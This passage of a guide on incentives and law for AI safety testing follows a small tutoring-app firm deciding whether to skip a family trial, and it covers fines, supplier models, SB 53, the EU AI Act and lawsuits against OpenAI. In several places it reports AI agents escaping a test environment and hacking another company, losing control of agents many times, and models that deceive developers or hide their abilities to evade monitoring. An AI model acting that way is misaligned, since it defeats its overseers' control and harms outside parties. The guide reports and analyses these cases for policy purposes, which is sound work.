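A fine of 3% of turnover would cost Marlow only $30,000, so it could never outweigh that gain. A fixed fine of $1 million would outweigh it if the chance of paying were above 12%. A law can cover both kinds of firm by setting the maximum fine at whichever amount is higher.

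Increasing a fine stops adding deterrence once the fine exceeds what Marlow can lose. If Marlow would go bankrupt after losing $400,000, a $1 million fine is no worse for its owners than a $400,000 one, and the chance of a penalty would have to exceed 30% to change the decision. Askell and colleagues make the same point about disasters, arguing that a company may give too little weight to harm that costs more than it could pay.

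For firms like Marlow, more frequent checks may therefore do more than larger fines. For example, a regulator could ask for the results of the family trial before the tutor goes on sale. Marlow could no longer hope that nobody would notice a missing trial, and the client would know that too.

### Losses that the fine leaves out

Most firms risk other losses besides a fine. These are hard to price, but leaving them out overstates the profit from cutting tests.

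An injured customer can sue for compensation whether or not a regulator acts. The amount depends on the harm, so it could far exceed a fixed fine. But the customer has to show that the product caused the harm, which is difficult when a child has talked to several chatbots as well as to friends and family.

A court or regulator may order a firm to stop selling a product, through an injunction or a withdrawal order. If the model in the earlier example earned the same amount each day, withdrawing it for more than 14 days would cost the firm more than the tests would have. If the chance of such an order were one in ten, the order would have to last more than 140 days to deter the firm. These figures stay the same for a more valuable product, because the gain from launching early and the loss from withdrawal grow together. This gives withdrawal orders an advantage over a fixed fine, which deters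 less as the product becomes more valuable.

A school or hospital may leave a supplier after one serious failure, and others may ask for stricter contracts. Anthropic's prospectus describes a similar risk, though it arose from a political dispute rather than a skipped test. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that its conflict with the Pentagon could harm its reputation and lead customers to delay or give up purchases. The conflict began when Anthropic refused to let its models be used for any lawful purpose, including mass surveillance within the United States. A firm can therefore also lose clients by keeping a safeguard, and the calculation should count that loss against keeping it.

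Engineers and safety researchers may resign if managers overrule them. The firm then has to replace them, and may delay its next product by more than the two weeks it saved by overruling them. This loss is greatest where specialists are scarce and can easily find other work.

After an accident, a firm may have to pay more for insurance or lose its coverage. The prospectus also warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A firm cannot pass such a loss on to its insurer, but it may ignore any part that exceeds its assets.

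These losses reduce the expected fine needed to deter the firm. If the firm in the example expects other losses of $40 million, cutting gains it only $12 million, and a 0.8% chance of the $1.5 billion fine is enough to deter it. If it expects other losses of $60 million, cutting loses money even without a fine. A rule may still be useful in that case, because managers under pressure may overlook losses that are uncertain and months away.

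Marlow could estimate on one page whether cutting the trial is profitable by writing down the gain, each possible loss, and a low and high guess for each loss's likelihood. If the low guesses favour cutting the trial and the high guesses favour running it, the guess that changes the answer is the one to investigate. The estimate measures only profit and includes harm to a child only if Marlow has to pay for that harm, so the founder could reasonably run the trial even when cutting it is more profitable.

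### When a weak rule makes the product less safe

So far, each firm has controlled the safety of its own product. The safety of Marlow's product also depends on its supplier. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a rule for a firm like Marlow can change how much the supplier spends on safety.

The regulator, the supplier and the downstream developer act in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the supplier's model, for the finished product, or for both.
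2. The supplier decides how much to invest in safety and in performance, or stays out of the market.
3. The downstream developer adds its own investment, or stays out.
4. The product goes on sale, and the two firms split the revenue in agreed shares.

Revenue rises with both safety and performance. Each firm pays for its own investment, and each extra unit costs more than the last.

In the simplest example, two firms split the revenue equally, and adding *x* units of safety costs a firm *x*². Each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, so a firm receives half a unit for every unit it adds. It stops adding safety when the next bit costs as much as its half of the revenue, which happens at 0.25. With no rule, the finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

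Suppose the regulator now requires a safety level of 0.4 in the finished product, which the product already exceeds, and requires nothing of the supplier. The supplier can then stop spending on safety, because the downstream developer will have to reach 0.4 without its help. The supplier's share of the revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it saves the 0.0625 it was spending, for a net gain of 0.0125. The product's safety falls to 0.4, and the downstream developer pays for all of it.

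The next table applies the model's equations to this rule and several others. Profits include each firm's earnings from performance, which stay the same throughout.

| Minimum for the supplier | Minimum for the finished product | Safety of the finished product | Supplier's profit | Downstream developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
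| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

A minimum of 0.6 on the finished product alone makes it safer but cuts the downstream developer's profit by about two thirds. If the supplier also has to reach 0.3, the product is just as safe and both firms earn more than they did with no rule. In the last row, safety doubles and the firms' combined profit is the highest that any pair of minimums produces in this example.

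The firms could not reach this outcome by promising each other to spend more. The downstream developer moves last, so it earns more by breaking its promise once the supplier has invested. The supplier foresees this and does not invest. Minimums for both firms remove that temptation, much as the expected penalty did for Marlow and Fernhill.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind will backfire whenever costs follow this general pattern and both firms would have invested in safety and performance without it. Letting the firms renegotiate their revenue shares did not prevent this. They found no backfiring when the minimum applied only to the supplier. Under similar conditions, there are also rules that benefit both firms, as long as safety work does not make performance work much cheaper or much more expensive.

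### How far to trust the result

The result rests on assumptions that may not hold for a firm like Marlow. It assumes that the regulator can measure safety as a single number, that penalties are strict enough that nobody ignores the minimum, and that customers pay more for a safer product. The proofs cover one supplier and one downstream developer, with no rival for either. They also assume that the downstream developer can add to the supplier's safety work but cannot undo it, whereas in practice adapting a model sometimes weakens its safeguards.

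Competition may make the largest difference. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier that serves several competing firms. The supplier invests in safety, then bargains with each firm over a fee for using its model. Accidents cost the firms money, so they will pay more for a safer model, which gives the supplier a reason to make the model safer.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety rule never reduces safety investment, and it has no effect if the minimum is below the level that the downstream firms would choose anyway. If the minimum is too high, some firms may stop using the supplier's model, or the supplier may leave the market. The supplier may still invest too little in safety, because its safety work benefits every downstream firm and its fees do not fully reward it for that. A requirement or subsidy for the supplier can help correct this.

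Tsoy's model also makes the strong assumptions that enforcement is perfect and downstream firms are alike, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. Nobody has yet tested either model against what real suppliers and their customers spend, so the disagreement about weak rules remains unresolved.

Marlow's position looks closer to Tsoy's model in that it competes with other firms and pays a fee instead of sharing its revenue. But it has little bargaining power, and its supplier probably serves thousands of other businesses. A rule covering only children's tutors in one country would be unlikely to change the supplier's overall spending. A similar rule for every business using the supplier's model might change it, and the risk of backfiring would then deserve more attention.

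Both models give a regulator reason to examine the supplier as well as Marlow, and to find out how safe products already are before setting a minimum. If most tutors already pass 90% of a set of child-safety tests, a law requiring 80% gives Marlow no argument against a client who wants to skip the family trial.

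## Establishing which laws, standards and guidance apply, and whether they are enforced

Marlow's founder wants to tell the tutoring chain that the law forbids launching without a family trial. That is true only if some law covers a twelve-person firm, is already in force, and requires a trial or something close to one. Each of the best-known AI laws fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

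Safety staff at a frontier developer work for a company covered by several laws, but most of these laws let the company choose its own tests.

### What a developer can say under each kind of rule

When someone wants to cut a test, what a rule demands matters more than who issued it.

| What the rule demands | What a developer can tell a client or manager | How they might reply |
|---|---|---|
| An act or a result, such as a test before sale | "We can't sell it until we've done this." | The rule doesn't cover this product, or hasn't started yet. |
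| A published safety plan, and keeping to it | "We told the public we'd run this test, so skipping it is illegal." | Then change the plan, or read it differently. |
| Disclosure | "We'd have to publish that we skipped it." | Hardly anyone will read that. |
| Nothing, because it only advises | "This is what a careful firm does." | Our rivals don't. |

One law can impose several of these demands, so a developer has to look at the particular duty, not just the name of the law.

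### Rules that require an act or a result

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving developers a legal reason to delay selling a product. It bans some uses of AI, regulates others as high-risk, and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, lists scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan among the high-risk uses.

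Article 9 of the Act requires a firm that builds a high-risk system to test it before sale, against measures and thresholds the firm chose in advance. If this article covered Marlow's tutor, the client could not get an earlier launch by offering to accept the risk.

Article 9 does not apply yet, though. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the final approval by the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. That was about five weeks before the deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

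- 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, such as exam scoring and recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic. She thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and that the EU has postponed them without fixing them. Because of the delay, safety staff who spent the spring of 2026 warning managers about the August deadline will also find it harder to interest them in the next one.

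Marlow's tutor may be high-risk, depending on what it does. The Act's list includes systems that score exams and systems that evaluate what students have learned, even when the purpose is to steer their lessons. A tutor that only helps children practise reading may not be covered. If the tutor grades each child's reading and the centres use the grades to place children in groups, Marlow should ask a lawyer before selling it in the EU.

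Even then, the fine might not worry a client. Under Article 99 of the Act as passed in 2024, a firm that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large firms and the lower for small ones, so Marlow would pay at most $30,000. Complying could cost about as much. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems.

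Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

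On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not list the evaluations a developer must run, so safety staff can tell a manager that the law requires testing but may still have to argue about whether it requires a particular two-week test.

Violating the Act's bans carries its largest penalties, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover according to Mills. Eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, have been banned since February 2025. A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent took effect in December 2026. When a ban applies, it quickly settles whether a developer can proceed, but few requests to shorten a test involve anything close to a banned practice.

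### Rules that hold a company to its own plan

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

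A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, lists what the framework has to describe. The main items are:

- how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- what it does to reduce that risk, and how it reviews those measures before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company
- how it uses outside assessors
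- how it protects unreleased models from theft
- how it responds to serious incidents
- how it manages risks from its own internal use of a model
- how it takes account of national and international standards

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

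Suppose a company's framework promises two weeks of outside testing before every major release. A rival launches a new model, and a manager wants to end testing after one week. Because of SB 53, safety staff can object that this would break the law as well as the company's promise, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

The manager could still change the framework. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes that a company has 30 days to update its framework after a material change. The company must also justify the change publicly, so an outside group can see that the company has weakened its promise, but possibly only after the model is on sale. A company's lawyers may also prefer to promise very little from the start, because "we assess models as appropriate" is much harder to break than "we test for two weeks".

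SB 53 also bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks, and it lets successful whistleblowers recover legal fees. Large frontier developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates on what they have done about each report. But the protection against retaliation covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on a product team who objects to a shortened test may not be covered.

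New York's RAISE Act is similar but starts a year later, on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and register with a new state office, which opened its online portal on 10 November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. RAISE has no whistleblower protection, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. An Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch.

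Both states' laws exclude almost every AI company. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a worry that firms will stay just under a threshold to avoid the duties. It also predicts that the law will act as a national standard, because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states. That would help safety staff elsewhere in the country, but only at the few companies the law covers.

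### Rules that require disclosure

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

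These reports give safety staff an argument for finishing assessments before launch. The company can't publish the results of an assessment it hasn't done, and the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A manager who wants to launch early would have to accept a report showing that the assessment wasn't done. The fines that WSGR Data Advisor describes apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones have less to fear.

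Incident reports have shorter deadlines. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

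If a company discovers on a Monday morning that thieves have taken a model's weights and that someone has been hurt as a result, New York's law, once in force, will require a report within 72 hours, by Thursday morning. California allows 15 days, until the Tuesday two weeks later, but only 24 hours if people are still in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The public will learn little from these reports. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that New York has exempted them from its public records law. California will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more candid with officials, but it also prevents clients from dropping a supplier because of what it reported.

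The list of incidents also has gaps. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says that none of California's disclosure rules applied and that OpenAI announced the incident itself. This fits the wording of the law, which covers four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, which for two of them means death or injury, and the fourth involves a model that deceives its own developer.

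### Codes, standards and other advice

Guidance is most useful to a developer when a law gives it some weight. The EU planned to give guidance this weight through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the matching part of the AI Act. A developer could then show a client specific steps and explain that following them is the safest way to comply.

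Most of these standards do not exist yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and the rest are still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

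For those models it points to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. The Commission presents the Code as a practical way to comply with the AI Act, but following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

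The Code has no fines of its own, but signing it affects how a company shows the Commission that it meets its duties. A signatory can point to the Code, while a company that hasn't signed must show that it complies in some other adequate way. Safety staff at a signatory can therefore argue that dropping a commitment in the Code would make it harder for the company to show that it complies.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, covers how an organisation manages AI. It calls for policies, clear responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular management reviews. An outside auditor can certify that a firm meets it. It sets no minimum standard for a product, so a certificate would show that Marlow has a process for deciding whether to hold a family trial, but not that Marlow held one.

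NIST, the US government's standards agency, published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It organises risk management under four headings: govern (assigning responsibility), map (working out where a system could cause harm), measure (testing for that harm) and manage (acting on the results). A companion document from 2024, NIST AI 600-1, applies the framework to generative AI. Both are free and voluntary, and a small firm can use them as a list of questions to ask.

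California's SB 53 can make this kind of advice binding on a large frontier developer. The company must describe in its published framework how it takes account of national and international standards, and the National Law Review article recommends aligning that framework with NIST AI 600-1 or ISO/IEC 42001. If the company commits to a NIST practice in the framework, the law requires it to follow that practice, though the company chooses which practices to include.

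### The main rules as of December 2026

| Rule | What it demands | Who it covers | Dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A plan and keeping to it; disclosure | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | In force since 1 January 2026. Release report at or before launch; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |
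| RAISE Act (New York) | A plan; disclosure | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Starts 1 January 2027, also the deadline to register. Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act: banned practices | Not doing them | Any firm active in the EU | Since February 2025, with a further ban from December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Acts and disclosure | Developers that offer such models in the EU, with more duties for the most capable | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
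| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Acts, including tests before sale | Mainly firms that build systems for listed uses | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Code of Practice | Keeping voluntary commitments | Companies that sign | Available since July 2025 | None of its own |
| EU harmonised standards | Nothing directly, but meeting them helps to show compliance | Firms the AI Act covers | One published in October 2026, others in development | None |
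| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nothing, unless a contract or law requires it | Any organisation | Available since 2023 | Loss of a certificate |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nothing; it advises | Any organisation | Available since 2023 | None |

Most of this table does not apply to Marlow. It rents its model, so it is not a frontier developer under California or New York law. If it sells in the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has required it since August 2026 to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. This is easy to do but doesn't help with the family trial.

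Older laws that don't mention AI may matter more to Marlow. In the United States, for example, a federal privacy law requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. The tutor's users are aged eight to eleven, so if the client wants to drop the consent screen because it puts families off, Marlow can refuse outright. It has no similar law to rely on when it comes to the trial.

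### Proposals that would change the rules

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed. Constantin, drawing on a Politico report, describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents. It also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a company's internal security.

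The law mostly concerns plans and disclosure, and the request would add a duty to act. That duty would also bind OpenAI's competitors, including Anthropic and Meta, which had disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's. But OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, covering only model conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. If agents damaged only the developer's own systems, the incident would apparently not count.

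California legislators went further on 7 December 2026, when Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 and Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AB 1 as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been at the start. Becker presented SB 27 together with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

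*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the bill's two main limits, which would start in April 2027. They would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The first would cap the share of computing power that these developers may use for frontier research. The second would make them wait before using a new model to speed up that research. Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors.

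These limits would take some decisions away from the company. The law would set the waiting period, so a researcher at a frontier developer would not need to persuade anyone to wait. SB 27 would slow the use of AI to build better AI, but the company could still sell the new model to customers during the waiting period, so the law would not directly prevent it from shortening safety tests to meet a launch date.

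Federal law could override state rules. In November 2025 a group of 36 state attorneys general opposed an attempt to do this through a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The following month President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Such an order doesn't cancel a state law, and companies still had to comply with California's SB 53 throughout 2026.

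Two later drafts in Congress would override state AI laws and impose new federal duties. The first came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on the second, which would give AI firms a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

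The Senate draft might be a good exchange for safety staff, because a power to block a model is a stronger argument against an early launch than a $1 million fine. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would suspend, for three years, state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had formally introduced that draft, and that it could conflict with parts of California's new bills. Until Congress passes a law, a developer should plan for the state laws as they stand.

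### Complaints about OpenAI's releases

No fine or court ruling under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. The nearest thing to a test of the law is two complaints by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that cannot enforce it.

The first complaint, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The company's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, called for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, and had therefore broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework.

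OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company read its framework as requiring the safeguards only for a model that had both high cybersecurity risk and the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had concluded from tests and the judgment of internal experts that its model lacked that ability. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure a model's ability to work independently.

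The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

Whoever is right, the dispute exposes a weakness in rules of this kind, because OpenAI wrote the requirement and then clarified its meaning in a safety report released with the model. An employee who argued for the safeguards before the launch would have faced a manager who read the requirement differently, with no outside authority to settle the disagreement. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

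The second complaint, in September 2026, was easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign each risk a tier from one to three. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the safety documents for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53 during the year.

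OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. The Midas Project objected that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. The tiers' absence is documented, but the claim that it broke the law is still only an allegation.

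If a court found three violations, the maximum fine would be $3 million. A fine of that size is unlikely to change a large company's decision about a release, but the finding could help safety staff because it would establish that a company has to do what its framework promises, even when it has done similar work under another name.

### California's suit against OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, California's attorney general had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI by the end of September 2026, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco.

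The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. The first is California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second covers public nuisance, a very old kind of claim against conduct that endangers or interferes with the community. The front page does not cite SB 53, but the state could still use it in the case because the unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may be one reason the state did not make it a main claim.

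The state alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous, tested them without adequate safeguards, and missed or ignored warning signs. It also alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading, and that the company broke its own policies because it put growth and rapid development first. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of withholding details from investigators.

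OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a way to identify agents that act against its instructions, and engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

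OpenAI announced the incident, so nobody disputes that it happened. The claims about what the company knew, whether it misled people and why it acted as it did are allegations that no court has ruled on. The charge that OpenAI put speed ahead of safety is relevant to commercial pressure, but a complaint gives only one side's case. Internal records and testimony would be better evidence, and a trial might make some of them public.

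Boone reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, remedies that go beyond what SB 53 offers. The unfair competition law caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. An order to change how a company tests its models could affect future launch dates in a way that a $1 million fine would not.

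These older laws would also probably remain in force under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which targets laws specifically about developing AI models. They apply regardless of a developer's computing power or revenue. If Marlow sells in California and claims on its app-store page that families have tried the tutor, launching without the trial could make that claim deceptive. This is the closest the law comes to requiring Marlow to run the trial, and it applies only if Marlow has made the claim.

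## Turning a rule into a condition for release

Marlow's draft app-store page says families have tried the tutor, but nothing in the ten-week plan connects this claim to the family trial. One engineer writes the store page and another runs the trial, so the founder could cancel the trial without anyone remembering the claim.

Marlow can prevent this by making the trial a release condition, with a date, a person responsible and a result that would stop the launch. It should do so before the client calls in week 6, because a condition first raised during the argument will look like an excuse.

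### Why developers find rules hard to use

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues studied how developers like Marlow handle safety when they build on someone else's model (*AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, 2025). They interviewed 16 developers for about an hour each, surveyed another 86, and classified 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms.

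At least 78% of the developers surveyed rated each of eight concerns, such as privacy leaks and harmful answers, very or extremely important. Developers' safety work was less consistent, especially at the start of a project. Of the 16 interviewees, 14 described testing a model's safety, but only five described looking up safety information about a model, and three described working out which topics would be sensitive for their users. Marlow's plan puts this kind of early work in weeks 1 and 2.

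The evidence that developers skip these early steps is fairly limited. The survey covered only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, so it did not measure these steps. However, the interviewers went through each stage of development in turn, which makes it less likely that people forgot to mention something.

Testing also varied widely. Some developers combined automated scores with human review, while others typed in a few random questions. One developer said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough".

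Gao and colleagues conclude that the main challenge is insufficient policy and guidance, which came up at every stage of development. 79% of survey respondents agreed that it was a problem. One interviewee cited a rule against using an "untrusted third-party library", meaning software components written by outsiders. Nobody had defined "untrusted", the interviewee said, "so sometimes we need to decide by ourselves".

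The survey scores do not clearly support calling this the main challenge. Respondents scored staff shortages and poor documentation higher (4.26 out of 5 each, against 4.01 for unclear policy). Lack of money and time, which clearer rules would not fix, also came up at every stage.

The sample has limits too. The researchers contacted 667 people through the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and 13 of them gave interviews. The other interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts. Few worked on systems whose failure could kill someone.

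Gao and colleagues recommend that policymakers publish a checklist of specific actions for each stage of development and keep it up to date. A developer can write its own version in the meantime.

### From a rule to a release condition

The procedure has five steps. This is how Marlow might fill them in for the family trial:

| Step | Marlow's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Translate the rule into a named test or document | The rule forbids misleading claims to customers. The test is a one-week trial with 40 families, followed by a two-page report. |
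| 2. Attach it to a stage of development | After the final repairs and retests, and before the store page goes live |
| 3. Give it an owner, a budget and a pass mark | The safety lead owns it, with $15,000 of staff time. To pass, the tutor must give no answer that either of two reviewers rates as harmful. Every staged message about self-harm or abuse must reach a trained person within five minutes. |
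| 4. Decide who may waive it, and how | Only the founder, in writing, before launch, and for this release only |
| 5. Set a route for disagreement | The safety lead can take it to the board, which answers within two working days. Marlow does not launch in the meantime. |

One rule may need several tests. For example, a duty to take "appropriate measures" to protect children could become a test of long conversations, a test of the alerts and a trial with families. Several rules can also share one process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" risk to cover both the catastrophic risks in California's law and the systemic risks in the EU's. But each promise still needs its own line in the release plan. Forlini found that risk tiers were missing from OpenAI's safety documents, and a template with a box for each promise would have made that gap obvious.

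A condition should depend on an event, such as the store page going live. If the plan only schedules the trial for week 10 and the launch moves to week 8, the trial will look like something Marlow can do after launch.

Starting some of the work early also helps. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary EU code for general-purpose models, asks developers to run lighter tests at set points during a model's development and a full risk assessment before it goes on the market. The chapter covers only the most capable models and was written on the assumption that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Marlow could still borrow the idea by letting five families try an unfinished tutor in week 5, when there would be time to fix any serious problem that appeared.

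The Commission's chapter suggests that a senior manager who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. A firm of twelve people can't fully separate these jobs, but it can choose a safety lead who isn't building the reading exercises. The trial needs its own budget line, because otherwise work on the exercises can use up the trial's staff time without anyone deciding to cut it.

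Marlow should set the pass mark before it sees any results, and should know how much a pass would prove. If none of the 40 families gets a harmful answer, the true share of families who would get one in a week could still be as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level. With only 10 families, it could be as high as 26%. The safety lead can cite these figures if the client suggests a smaller trial.

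**Waivers.** Nobody at Marlow can waive the law against misleading claims, but the founder can remove the legal reason for the trial by deleting the claim from the store page. Marlow should treat that deletion as a waiver and record who asked for it, why, what protection will replace the trial, and when the waiver ends.

At OpenAI, the people who can overrule safety advice are also responsible for the business. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group of company leaders recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The committee can do this only if it knows which recommendations leadership rejected and why. The European Commission's chapter addresses this by asking developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to list and explain every departure from them.

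A launch should wait while the board considers an objection to it. Otherwise, anyone who wants to launch can get their way by delaying a response. Suppose Marlow's board consists of the founder, the investor and a retired head teacher. The safety lead should be able to write to all three directly, because the founder may have made the disputed decision and the investor wants paying users by the autumn.

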